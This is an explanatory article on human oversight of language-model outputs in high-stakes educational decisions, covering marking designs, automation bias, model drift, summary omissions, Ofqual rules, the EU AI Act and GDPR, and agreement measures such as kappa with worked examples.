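# Human oversight of language model outputs in high-stakes educational decisions

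## What the tools do and where a person can check them

Human oversight of language model outputs in education means the ways people can understand, check, correct or reject what software produces about a student, a teacher or a school. A language model is a system trained on large amounts of text that can generate, summarise, classify or score text, often from written instructions alone. Schools, universities and examination bodies use these models, along with older and more specialised marking software, to mark essays, flag suspect work, sort applications and summarise comments and reports. Some of the output is only a comment on a draft, but some contributes to a final grade, an admission decision or a misconduct finding. It is not settled how much of the underlying text a qualified person has to read before those decisions stand.

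### One essay, from submission to result

In Estonia's national school-leaving exam, final-year upper secondary students choose one of four topics and write about 400 words. The essay is worth up to 60 points, and the result affects access to further education. Two experts mark each essay blind, and the student receives the mean of their marks. If the marks differ by more than 30 per cent, a third expert also marks the essay. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, report figures from the agency that runs the exam. In 2024, 8.5 per cent of 7,672 essays needed a third marking, and seven needed a fourth. The agency also handled 96 appeals that year, and 60 per cent of them ended in a higher mark.

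To find out whether software could take on part of this human work, Karjus and colleagues gave commercial language models some 1,500 essays from a trial of the digital exam. With each essay they included the marking rubric and an outline of the task, and they asked for a score with a short justification. They propose using the model to support assessors, who would remain responsible for the final mark.

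Suppose a model took the place of one of the two experts. Before any student sits the exam, the exam body can run the model on essays that experts have already marked, and can refuse to use it. The next chance to intervene is at intake, because most exam scripts in England are still handwritten. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for the exams regulator Ofqual, Williamson warns that handwriting recognition built on language models may replace the word on the page with a more common one, or "correct" what looks like an error. The software would then mark something the student did not write. A person would need to see the scan to catch this.

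After the model scores an essay, an expert can mark it too, with or without seeing the model's score first. If the two marks differ widely, another person can settle the difference. When marks are converted to grades, the exam body can order another reading of essays close to the boundary between two grades. After the results are released, a student can ask for the essay to be marked again (a rescore). The exam body can also check the whole cohort for signs that the model scored essays on one topic or from one group of students lower than the experts did.

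Faults are harder to correct the later they are found. A fault found during the trial takes some effort to fix and may lead to the loss of a contract. If the same fault is found on appeal, a student may already have lost a place, and someone has to decide what to do about everyone who did not appeal.

### Why a missing fact is harder to find than a wrong mark

Most of these tools either classify text or summarize it. Classification tools assign a text to a category, such as machine-written or not, shortlist or reject, or complaint or praise. Marking is also classification, since marks are ordered categories. Summary tools reduce many comments, or one long file, to a page.

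A person needs only the essay and the mark scheme to check a mark, but checking can still be difficult. Some schemes specify a single right answer, others list points to look for, and others describe levels of quality and leave the examiner to choose the best fit. Williamson notes that this last kind may allow a range of legitimate marks. Researchers therefore compare the machine's mark with a reference mark, which is either one human mark or the consensus of several, though this reference can be unreliable.

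A summary can go wrong by invention or by omission. A careful reader can look for the source of an invented statement, but when something is omitted, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) put it in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, there is no stretch of output to inspect. If four of 300 student comments on a course describe a lecturer humiliating people in class, a summary about clear slides and slow feedback might still be accurate in every sentence. A head of department who read only the summary would not know about the four comments.

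Hospital data suggest that omissions are common. *OmitEHR* (2026), a paper on machine summaries of patient records, cites a review of 147 summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 invented statements. It also cites an evaluation of emergency department summaries, in which 47 per cent had omissions and 42 per cent had invented statements. These proportions may not hold for summaries of student files, but the person checking them faces the same difficulty.

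Having a second model check the output does not solve the problem of missing content. *One note in three* (2026), on software that writes up medical consultations, reports that models could tell notes with added or altered content from clean ones, scoring 0.79 to 0.94 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. For missing content, they scored 0.50 to 0.63. Karkehabadi and colleagues instead changed one fact in the source text and measured how much less probable the summary became under a language model, expecting a larger drop if the summary contained that fact. On 80 matched pairs of summaries, with and without the fact, the method scored 0.76 to 0.83 (again, 0.5 is chance), but a simpler version fell to about 0.6 after they subtracted the effect of rewording alone. The method also requires someone to name the fact beforehand, which takes a good deal of knowledge about what the summary should contain.

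### Scoring engines and general language models

A scoring engine is software that learns from answers people have already marked, then predicts the marks people would give to new answers to the same question. In outline, examiners first mark a large batch of answers to one question. The software turns each answer into numbers, called features, such as its length or a measure of how complex its vocabulary is. An algorithm then finds a formula that combines these numbers to match the examiners' marks as closely as possible. The developers test the formula on marked answers kept out of the training, and if it does well enough, they freeze it and use it to mark everyone else's answers. In older engines, people choose the features, and an expert can follow the arithmetic from essay to mark. Newer engines use neural networks that derive their own features, and even the designers cannot follow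 how these produce a mark.

A general language model with a rubric skips most of these steps. Its developer has already trained it on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. The exam body writes instructions that include the mark scheme, perhaps adds a few marked examples, and pastes in the essay. The model then generates a mark as it would any other text. Williamson points out that directing a model to apply a mark scheme does not build the scheme into the model. Developers can also take an approach between the two by training a general model further on marked answers. Like a scoring engine, this kind of model needs marked answers.

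General models interest exam bodies because they don't need marked answers for training. High-stakes exams in England use new questions each session and almost never try them out on students first, so there are no marked answers to train an engine on. But marked answers were also used to test the engine, and without them nobody knows how well a general model marks a particular question. Williamson cites advice that people should mark some answers to each new question anyway, which removes a good part of the saving.

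Conventional engines and language models also differ in stability. A conventional engine with a frozen formula gives the same essay the same mark every time, but a language model may not, partly because generation usually involves some chance and partly because the company behind the model can change it. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary exam on a scale of 0 to 1,000, and compared five pairs of older and newer models. In every pair, the newer model was harsher or more lenient than the older one, by up to 133 points. One provider withdrew a model partway through the study. Averaging several runs of the same model made the marks steadier but not more accurate. The study is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and every model ran on one company's platform, but Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses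 and analyses before collecting the data and reported the predictions that failed.

A tool's accuracy can stay the same while its answers change. Fox, Robles and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment*, asked two tools to sort twelve maths tasks by how much thinking they demand, then asked them again seven weeks later. Google's Gemini, updated in the meantime, got seven right both times, but only four of those tasks were the same. Coteach, a tool built for maths teaching, fell from nine right to six. Twelve tasks is a very small sample, and ordinary variation between runs may explain some of these changes. Still, a school that had tested Coteach at the end of October would have had an out-of-date result by Christmas.

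Sunkavalli found that marking the same 20 essays with the old and new versions was enough to detect four of the five shifts reliably, while the smallest shift needed about 100 essays. Somebody has to schedule this check and have the authority to stop the marking if it finds a shift.

### What makes a decision high-stakes

A high-stakes decision is one with lasting consequences for a student, teacher or school. The stakes depend on what happens as a result of the output, whether anyone can undo it, and whether the person affected has a realistic chance of appeal.

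The same output can have minor or serious consequences, depending on how it is used. The rubric for the Estonian trial exam scores argumentation from 0 to 3. If a model gives a practice draft a 1, with a note that the examples do not support the claim, the student can rewrite the paragraph, ignore the note or ask the teacher about it. A mistaken note might waste an evening. In the final exam, the same 1 counts toward a total that affects the student's next school or course. The student may never see the note, and the course may be full by the time an appeal succeeds.

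*Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) lists diagnostic feedback and help with sorting a teacher's workload among the low-stakes uses, and cautions that a good result on one dataset does not establish reliability for assessment. In *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement*, Bulut, Beiting-Parrish and colleagues (2024) also distinguish practice tests from assessments that can affect a student's education and career, but add that a badly designed practice test serves students poorly too.

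A teacher could tolerate a model that marks drafts too harshly, but when there is a pass mark, losing even one point can make a student fail. When Sunkavalli set a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000, 56 per cent of all the essays passed on their human marks but failed on one harsh model's marks. After an adjustment based on 100 human-marked essays, the model still wrongly failed 10 per cent and wrongly passed 16 per cent. The human marks came from practice-essay websites and are open to dispute.

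According to the testing literature that Williamson reviews, a machine's mark needs stronger evidence behind it when it stands alone than when it only checks a human mark, and stronger evidence still when it makes up most of the final result.

### Who marks and who checks

People often respond to worries about using language models in high-stakes educational decisions by promising a human in the loop, meaning that a person acts on each output before it takes effect. The term doesn't specify what that person reads or when they read it.

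In the most cautious arrangement, people do the marking and the machine serves as a check. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014) describes its use in the GRE, a test for admission to graduate study. One person marked the essay, and a scoring engine marked it in the background. If the two agreed, the human mark stood. If not, a second person read the essay and the two human marks were averaged, unless they were more than a point apart, in which case a further reader was brought in. The engine's mark never entered the score. ETS, the organisation behind the test, says the second reader might find that the first marker was tired or that features of the essay had misled the engine. This design misses errors that the person and the engine share, for instance if both over-reward a long and fluent essay with little in it. It also needs a human marker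 for every essay.

If the order is reversed, so that the machine proposes a mark and a person decides, the reviewer can catch gross failures, such as a high mark for an essay on the wrong topic, but may miss smaller errors because of automation bias or anchoring. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. Anchoring is the influence of a number seen first on a later judgement, and it can affect even a conscientious reviewer who reads every line. Bulut and colleagues name automation bias as a significant challenge for educational measurement. Williamson adds that people may be worse at checking than at the original task, especially when most of what they see is correct and the process lets them skip the thinking that marking requires. Researchers have begun to test this in experiments on teachers. Under one legal argument in Williamson's paper, if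 the reviewer accepts the mark without checking it, the machine has made the decision, even if the procedure says the reviewer did.

Anchoring is avoided if the person and the machine mark independently and a third person resolves their differences. This is the Estonian design with software as one of the markers. Its weakness is that a third person reads the essay only when the gap between the two marks is large enough. Marks of 28 and 34 out of 60 would be averaged to 31 without a third reading, so the essay would pass at a pass mark of 30 even if 28 were the right mark. Consistently harsh marking can also fail to trigger a third reading. The most severe model in Sunkavalli's study marked 189 points below the human reference on average, or 19 per cent of the scale. A typical gap of that size would not reach a trigger set at 30 per cent of the scale, but averaging the two marks would take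 about 95 points off the typical essay.

Under selective review, the machine marks everything and people check some of it. Texas uses a version of this for written answers in its state tests. The exam body can pick essays by chance, by closeness to a grade boundary or by the system's own uncertainty. A random sample gives an estimate of how often the machine errs, but corrects only the essays in the sample. Review near the boundary catches small errors that would change a grade, but misses an excellent essay wrongly placed in the middle of a lower band. Review by uncertainty works only if the uncertainty reflects how likely the mark is to be wrong, and a language model's built-in probabilities reflect how likely the next piece of text is. Williamson also raises a fairness problem, because students in the same exam would in practice face slightly different criteria depending on who or what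 marked their essays. If a reviewer finds a bad mark that nobody can explain, it is unclear whether people should re-mark everything.

Similarly, when people mark exams in England, a second examiner is unlikely to look at a mark unless a quality check selects it or someone queries the result. But a fault in a single model can affect every candidate's script, whereas a tired examiner's mistakes affect only the scripts that examiner marks.

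The arrangement with the least human oversight lets the machine mark and involves people only on appeal. Ofqual's rules prohibit this for the qualifications it regulates, because AI may not be the sole means of deciding a student's mark. Appeals depend on students suspecting an error and thinking it worth contesting, and students rarely contest a mark that is too high. In Estonia in 2024, there was about one appeal for every 80 essays. Most appeals succeeded, which suggests that some marks were worth challenging but does not show how many of the unchallenged marks were also wrong. Appeals are even less effective for checking summaries, because students seldom find out that their comments were left out.

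Some testing programmes also have statisticians watch the pattern of machine marks. They can notice when a whole cohort's marks drop overnight, but they don't read individual students' essays. Williamson leaves open whether this monitoring should count as human review.

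## What regulators require and the reasons they give

Ofqual told awarding organisations in September 2023 that they may not use AI as the sole marker of a student's work, as the education magazine Tes reported in *Exams*. These organisations set exams and issue qualifications. One of them, Gateway Qualifications, quotes the definition behind the rule in *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*. An assessor is "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking" and who judges a student's level against a set of criteria. Software is not a person, so it cannot be the only assessor. Gateway Qualifications applies the rule to all its qualifications, including those that schools and colleges mark themselves.

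Ofqual's general conditions also require assessors to understand the criteria and apply them accurately and consistently. A very good model might be accurate and consistent, but Williamson holds that current models have no understanding in the human sense. In announcing Williamson's paper, Ofqual (2026) called AI promising for quality checks and marker training but "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking".

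Williamson usually describes the rule as a ban on AI as the only means of deciding a mark, but once describes it as a ban on AI as a "sole or primary marker". A teacher who glances at a model's mark and confirms it might satisfy the narrower version but would probably breach the wider one.

Awarding organisations have begun to fill the gap. NCFE's *Using AI to assist marking and feedback* allows schools and colleges that teach NCFE courses to use AI to help with marking without asking permission, but they must tell NCFE's quality assurers. NCFE's *Using AI with confidence* adds that they must train assessors, make clear who is accountable for the final mark, and give guidance on what to do when an assessor disagrees with the software. Universities award their own degrees, which Ofqual does not regulate. The University of Birmingham's *Principles on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools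 to Support Grading* allow AI to support marking that counts towards a degree, but external examiners from other institutions should then see samples of the work along with the grading decisions.

### Why Ofqual wants a person to judge

Ofqual has five objectives in regulating AI, including fair treatment of students, valid qualifications and public confidence. Williamson's paper provides most of the argument for them. In the account Williamson adopts, academic judgement means thinking about someone else's thinking, as when an examiner reads an answer and works out what the student has understood. Software calculates, which Williamson calls reckoning, but does not judge in this sense.

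But experts use their judgement at different moments for different questions. If the right answer is "oxygen", they use it when they write the question and decide which misspellings to accept and whether to accept the chemical symbol. Anyone, or a simple program, can then apply those rules. With a long history essay, experts do much of the judging as they read. The argument from judgement therefore gives little reason to have a person mark one-word answers, but a much better reason to have a person mark essays.

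If a model gave the same marks as a good examiner, why would it matter that no judgement lay behind them? Ofqual's reasons are not equally convincing as answers to this question.

A mark is valid if it reflects what the exam should measure. In the testing literature that Williamson reviews, agreement with human marks is not sufficient proof of validity, because a machine can arrive at similar marks using different features of the essay. Suppose the better students in a trial write longer essays. A machine that rewards length will agree well with the examiners until students find out and start padding. Ofqual also requires marking to consider all the admissible evidence in an answer, and without further investigation nobody could tell whether a neural network had ignored the second half of an essay.

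Better models could resolve much of the concern about validity, but they would need to do more than reach agreement on a trial sample. They would also have to avoid rewarding padding, cover the whole mark scheme and perform well in the particular exam. Williamson accepts that such evidence is possible but finds that it is not yet widely available for high-stakes qualifications. Where better models could resolve the concerns about validity, those concerns are a reason to wait.

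Part of the validity argument would remain, however. Baird and Black (2013), whom Williamson cites, point out that curriculum-based exams do not measure a well-defined trait in the way a psychological test tries to. Examiners mark according to values they draw from their discipline, their knowledge of how students learn it, and the wider culture. If that is right, the correct mark for an essay is whatever informed examiners would agree on, and a model is accurate only if it agrees with them. Examiners' standards also change, so a model trained on this year's marks would apply this year's idea of a good essay to students five years from now. Even if a model matched examiners perfectly, some examiners would have to keep marking, or the model's standards would soon be out of date. This is a good reason to keep a body of working examiners, though it does not show that one of them must read every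 script.

**Fairness.** In a 2024 study that Williamson describes, Johnson and Zhang asked GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced, to score essays and predict the writers' race or ethnicity. It predicted ethnicity better than it predicted the score. The researchers also found differences in marking between the predicted groups and could not determine which features of the essays caused them. More accurate models might narrow such differences, but average accuracy can rise while a small group's marks stay too low, so exam bodies would have to check each group separately.

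The kind of error matters as well as the amount. Newton (2023), again in Williamson's account, observes that parents and students tolerate random marking errors more readily than bias. He reasons that societies adopted qualifications to share out opportunities without bribery or nepotism, and that random error favours nobody. An exam body would therefore find it hard to defend replacing many scattered human errors with fewer machine errors that kept affecting the same students.

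**Transparency.** Students should be able to find out what an exam rewards, which is one reason exam bodies in England publish past papers. Williamson describes a possible future in which machine marks are accurate and the evidence convinces specialists, but students and the public still cannot understand how the system produces them. To fix this, developers would need models that people can interpret, and improving a model's accuracy does not necessarily make it easier to interpret.

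**Accountability and appeals.** Someone must be responsible for a wrong mark and able to change it. The UK government's principles for AI include "contestability and redress", the ability to challenge a decision and have it corrected. As long as a model made any mistakes, students would need a person with the authority to overrule it, because a frozen scoring engine would return the same mark for the same script. A more accurate model would only reduce the number of appeals that deserve to succeed. Williamson mentions appeals only in passing. This is a weakness, because for most students an appeal is the only time anyone accounts for their mark.

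An awarding organisation can take responsibility for a machine's marks, as it does now for the marks of the seasonal examiners it hires, so accountability does not require a person to mark every script.

Williamson reports that Baird and colleagues (2024) describe exams as an implied contract, in which students take the same test as everyone else on the promise that universities and employers will honour the result. A qualification holds its value only while people trust it. Students in England currently expect their work to be marked by experts who understand it, and changes to such expectations can provoke a strong reaction. In August 2020, after the pandemic had forced the cancellation of exams, students received A-level grades adjusted by an algorithm, and the government abandoned those grades four days later.

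Using a more accurate model would not fulfil a promise about who reads students' work. But an exam body could change that promise. If it announced machine marking years ahead and explained it well, students might accept it, and the argument from public expectation would then weaken.

Removing human markers would have drawbacks even if every mark were right and the public approved. Bennett and Zhang (2015), quoted by Williamson, ask what happens to a person's writing when they know that the audience cannot understand it or react to it, and nobody has a firm answer. Williamson also notes that many examiners are practising teachers who take what they learn from marking back to the classroom. If exam bodies stopped hiring them, schools would lose that knowledge, and fewer people would be able to recognise when a machine had started to go wrong. Paid training could replace some of the experience,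 but Williamson expects it would be easy to cut once the initial enthusiasm had passed.

These are real reasons to value human judgement apart from its accuracy, but most of them concern the system as a whole. They support having many teachers mark many scripts each year, and are less useful for deciding whether a person must read a particular student's essay. The best reason to require that is still the risk that the student's mark is wrong.

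### The reply that people are hard to explain too

Human markers disagree with one another, and psychologists have long known that people cannot fully and accurately explain how they reach decisions. Zerilli and colleagues (2019), whose argument Williamson sets out at length, conclude that critics hold AI to an "unrealistically high standard". They argue that if society accepts opaque decisions from people, it should not reject machines for being opaque.

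Maclure (2021) replies that the comparison should be between whole processes, not individual minds. Courts surround judges with procedures designed to neutralise their individual failings, so nobody relies on a single judge's unaided mind. Exam bodies do something similar when they train markers on a common standard and monitor their marks during the session.

The checks around human marking are a fair reason to prefer it, but not a decisive one, because exam bodies can also check machine marking by testing the system beforehand, sampling its marks and monitoring the results. They would have to design these checks for the errors machines make, which may differ from those that existing checks were built to catch. The human process also has limits, since in England a second examiner sees few individual scripts.

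Adams (2023) argues that even when people do not explain their decisions, others can usually make sense of them because they share the same norms. A student who is told that an essay missed the top level for lack of evidence can check that reason against the mark scheme and the essay, whatever the examiner was thinking. A language model can generate the same sentence, but Williamson cites research showing that such explanations need not reflect how the model arrived at its mark, and warns against treating them as insight into the process. An examiner's stated reason may also be a rationalisation, so the difference between people and machines is not clear-cut. In both cases the reason is useful to the student if it fits the essay, and someone competent has to read the essay to check that it does.

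### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The European Union's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, lists uses of AI that can seriously affect people's lives, including four in education (Annex III). The Act permits these uses and does not require a person to do the marking, but it imposes duties on those who build and use the systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of each educational use, and the table below sets out some of them.

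| Use listed in Annex III | Examples that count as high-risk | Examples outside the list or exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding admission, or assigning people to schools and courses | Evaluating applications; deciding who is eligible for a scholarship | A chatbot that answers general questions about admission; software that indexes and translates application files |
| Evaluating learning outcomes | Proposing grades for tests that count towards a final result | Pronunciation feedback that teachers do not use for grades; software that averages existing grades |
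| Assessing what level of education a person should receive | Placement tests; sorting students with special needs into programmes | Analysing national trends; generating questions for an educator's own assessment |
| Monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests | Watching candidates in an online exam | Checking homework for plagiarism |

Human involvement does not take a system off this list. The European Commission reasons that it cannot change what someone will use the system for, so software that proposes exam grades is high-risk even if a teacher approves each one. Classification does depend on how the output is used. A learning assistant that only gives students feedback is not on the list, but one whose end-of-unit reports help the teacher decide final grades is.

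The list covers cheating during supervised tests, but the Commission excludes plagiarism checks on homework, essays and other assignments that students complete unsupervised. Software that reports coursework as machine-written seems to be excluded for the same reason, although a misconduct finding can harm a student more than a low mark in one exam. England's regulator, Ofqual, has addressed this more directly. It advises awarding organisations to treat detection tools as one source of evidence in malpractice cases and never rely on them alone, according to Digital Watch's *England’s Ofqual advises awarding bodies on AI risks in qualifications*.

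Decisions about teachers come under a separate heading, employment, which covers systems that monitor and evaluate people's performance at work. A model that summarised student comments for a lecturer's appraisal could well be high-risk under that heading.

Article 14 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, to build it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override a result. Article 26 requires the deployer of a high-risk system, here the school, university or exam body, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) notes that deployers must also tell people when AI is used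 in decisions about them.

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 explicitly requires the overseer to read the essay. Article 14 concerns what an overseer is able to do, so a provider could comply with it even if a school's staff approved every mark without reading the essays. The school might then breach Article 26, such as by giving reviewers so many essays that they had no time to use their authority. The wording leaves room for dispute on this point.

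The European Commission describes human review in more demanding terms for software that looks for odd patterns in past human decisions, such as a teacher suddenly marking one group harshly. This software can be exempt from the high-risk rules only if nobody changes a decision without proper human review. That review must be meaningful and comprehensive, and it must cover the material behind the original assessment as well as the software's output.

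None of the high-risk duties applies to education yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 (ITPro, *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*).

### A summary for an admissions panel

Suppose a university receives 3,000 applications, each containing a transcript, a personal statement and two references. It has a language model summarize each one in a page, and three academics read the summaries and decide whom to admit. The university wants to know whether the system is high-risk.

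A language model that assists in admission decisions is high-risk under the EU AI Act unless an exception applies, because the European Commission includes systems that assist in these decisions along with those that make them. Article 6(3) exempts systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of something a person has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions, or merely prepare for an assessment. If the model is used before any person has assessed the applicants, only the exceptions for procedural and preparatory tasks could fit.

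The university could cite two of the Commission's exemptions, one for software that extracts information from CVs, cover letters and transcripts into a structured format, and one for "text and speech processing" that helps staff handle application files. A page listing each applicant's grades, subjects and previous schools would closely resemble these examples.

A written summary is harder to defend. The Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly and accepts a task as preparatory only if its output is a general input to the decision. Its example is a tool that finds the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim without analysing the claim itself, whereas a summary of an applicant's file is about the particular case. The Commission also does not treat software as merely procedural if it labels material as useful or less useful. In its example, a tool for visa files qualifies only if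 it does not filter out or hide documents. A summary has to leave things out, and if the model omits a referee's remark that the applicant was caring for a sick parent during the exams, it has in effect labelled that remark less useful.

A system that profiles people does not qualify for the exemption and is always high-risk, even if its task is narrow. Data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance, reliability or likely behaviour. The Commission expects that systems on the education list will often involve profiling. The comment "Able mathematician, limited evidence of commitment" evaluates the applicant, whereas "Mathematics: 17 out of 20" only repeats a fact in the file. A model asked for a helpful page about an applicant could easily include an evaluation even if nobody requested one.

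If the summariser's output goes to a second program that ranks the applicants, the Commission would treat the two programs as one high-risk system, even if the summariser alone might have qualified for an exception.

A structured extract probably qualifies for an exception if it contains no evaluation and the panel still reads the files, but a free-text summary that the panel reads instead of the files probably does not. This is an inference from similar examples, because none of the Commission's education examples involves a summary for a panel. The guidelines are also a draft, so the final wording may differ. The European Commission published them on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026).

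The provider initially decides whether an exception applies, and it does not need prior approval. According to the copy of Article 6 in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, it must document its reasoning and register the system. A company that sells a general summarising tool may never have considered its use in admissions. If a university uses it that way, Article 25 of the Act can make the university the provider, with all of a provider's duties. Admissions staff who paste files into a general chatbot are unlikely to be aware of this.

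### When a decision counts as solely automated

Human involvement has little effect on whether the AI Act treats a system as high-risk, but it can determine whether Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly consented to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

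An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off each result. European data protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines they revised in 2018. They wrote that human oversight must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. For an exam mark, that data would surely include the script. The guidelines are influential but do not bind the courts.

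In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union also held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored how likely a person was to repay a loan, and a lender refused that person credit. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court reasoned that accepting this argument would let the agency disclaim the decision, while the lender would be unable to explain the score.

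A company that scores applicants for universities could be in SCHUFA's position if admissions staff nearly always followed its scores. An exam body whose examiners routinely confirmed a model's marks would face a similar argument, even if a person formally awarded each one. The judgment concerned a number, and it is less clear whether a written summary could count in the same way. Still, a panel that had read nothing else about an applicant would be drawing strongly on the summary.

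The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten the rules on solely automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act does not specify how much of a file a reviewer must read, but ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

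The Act also loosened the general restriction. Organisations may now fully automate significant decisions if they inform the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Student files often contain such data, for example when an applicant says that illness caused a poor grade.

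An awarding organisation in England could therefore comply with data protection law by having a machine do all the marking and a person hear appeals, and still break Ofqual's rule. No rule like Ofqual's applies to university admissions. If a university's staff follow a model's output without reading the applications, the main legal question is whether their involvement was meaningful.

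## How closely model marks match expert marks

Whether a person needs to read every script depends partly on how often a model would get the mark wrong. Researchers estimate this by giving a model scripts that experts have already marked and comparing the two sets of marks. These agreement studies can show how many results the model's marks would have changed. The findings apply only to scripts like those in the sample, and researchers have to assume that the experts' marks are worth matching.

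In *AI-assisted grading and personalized feedback in large political science classes*, Heinrich, Baily and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned students' short answers to be marked by either the instructor or GPT-4, a model that OpenAI has since replaced. Students asked for a re-mark of 1.4 per cent of the answers, and did so slightly more often when the instructor had marked them. This suggests that students did not find GPT-4 unfairly harsh. But each answer had only one mark, so we can't compare GPT-4's mark with the instructor's for the same answer. The re-mark requests also don't show whether GPT-4 was too generous, because no student complained about a mark that was too high.

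### Exact agreement, mean difference and kappa

Exact agreement is the share of scripts on which the expert and the model give the same mark. It is easy to understand, but it treats an error of one mark and an error of ten as equally bad. The mean difference is the model's mark minus the expert's, averaged over all scripts. It shows whether the model is harsh or lenient overall, but errors in opposite directions cancel out. Many researchers therefore also report the average size of the error, ignoring its direction.

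Quadratic weighted kappa compares the disagreement between two markers with the disagreement that chance would produce:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) ÷ (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of scripts to which the expert gave mark i and the model gave mark j. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if the model's marks were shuffled at random among the scripts. It equals the number of scripts the expert marked i times the number the model marked j, divided by the total number of scripts. The weight wᵢⱼ is the squared gap between the two marks, so a gap of three marks counts nine times as much as a gap of one. Both sums run over every pair of marks. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

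Suppose an expert and two models each give ten essays a mark out of 10, and the pass mark is 5. The marks in bold differ from the expert's.

| Essay | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Model X | 1 | 2 | **5** | **5** | **4** | **4** | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Model Y | **2** | **1** | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | **8** | **7** | 8 |

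Model X's marks differ from the expert's by one on four of the ten essays, two too high and two too low. Exact agreement is therefore 60 per cent, and the mean difference is zero. The squared gaps total 4. If the marks were paired at random, the average squared gap would be 10, or 100 over ten essays. Kappa is therefore 1 − 4/100, or 0.96, and researchers commonly call anything above 0.8 almost perfect. Yet Model X passed two students whom the expert failed (C and D) and failed two whom the expert passed (E and F).

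Model Y makes the same number of errors, of the same size, and scores the same on all three measures. Its errors are all well away from the pass mark, so every student still gets the correct pass or fail result. To find out how many of these results would change, an exam body has to count them.

Kappa also depends on how widely the marks are spread. If the expert had given three essays a 4, four a 5 and three a 6, four errors like Model X's would produce a kappa of only 0.67, because marks this close together would differ less by chance. Comparing kappas from different groups of students is therefore risky.

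### Psychology essays at three universities

Most UK universities sort marks out of 100 into degree bands: first (70 and above), upper second (60s), lower second (50s), third (40s) and fail. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, which a Cambridge-led team of psychologists and AI specialists released in May 2026, tested how often models put an essay in the same band as the university had. The team collected 761 essays that 125 psychology students had submitted for formal assessment between 2022 and 2025. The university had already marked each essay through its usual process, which includes staff checking one another's marking (moderation).

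The team used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since. The team tried 27 versions of the instructions with each model, varying how much of the mark scheme they included, whether they gave the usual spread of marks, and whether the model marked the essay as a whole, criterion by criterion, or by choosing a band first. The team picked the best instructions using 153 of the essays, then combined the three models' marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models. The final results include those 153 essays, which may make the models look slightly better than they are.

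| University | Essays | Same band as the expert mark | Average gap in marks | Quadratic weighted kappa | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

The rank correlation measures how similarly the models and the experts ordered the essays, with 1 meaning the same order. The combined mark fell in the expert's band for about 44 per cent of the 761 essays. This is roughly what one would expect from the average gaps. If essays are spread evenly across a band ten marks wide, an error of five marks moves half of them into another band.

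According to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, the researchers suspect that the results differed because the range of marks was narrowest at Cambridge and widest at Manchester Metropolitan. A model that gives most essays a middling mark will often pick the right band if most essays are middling. But a narrow range usually lowers kappa, and Cambridge also had the highest kappa, so the range is unlikely to fully explain the difference. The type of assessment varied too. The Cambridge essays all came from supervised exams, while Manchester Metropolitan's were coursework and Nottingham's were a mixture. The study cannot separate the effects of mark range and assessment type. It does show that a university should not rely on another university's results, and OpRaise recommends that each one test a model on its own students' work.

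### Marks pulled towards the middle

All three models disagreed with the experts most about the best and the worst essays. On average, the models gave several marks fewer than the experts to an essay the experts had marked at 75, and several more to an essay the experts had marked at 50. The models' marks matched the experts' on average only around the upper 50s and low 60s.

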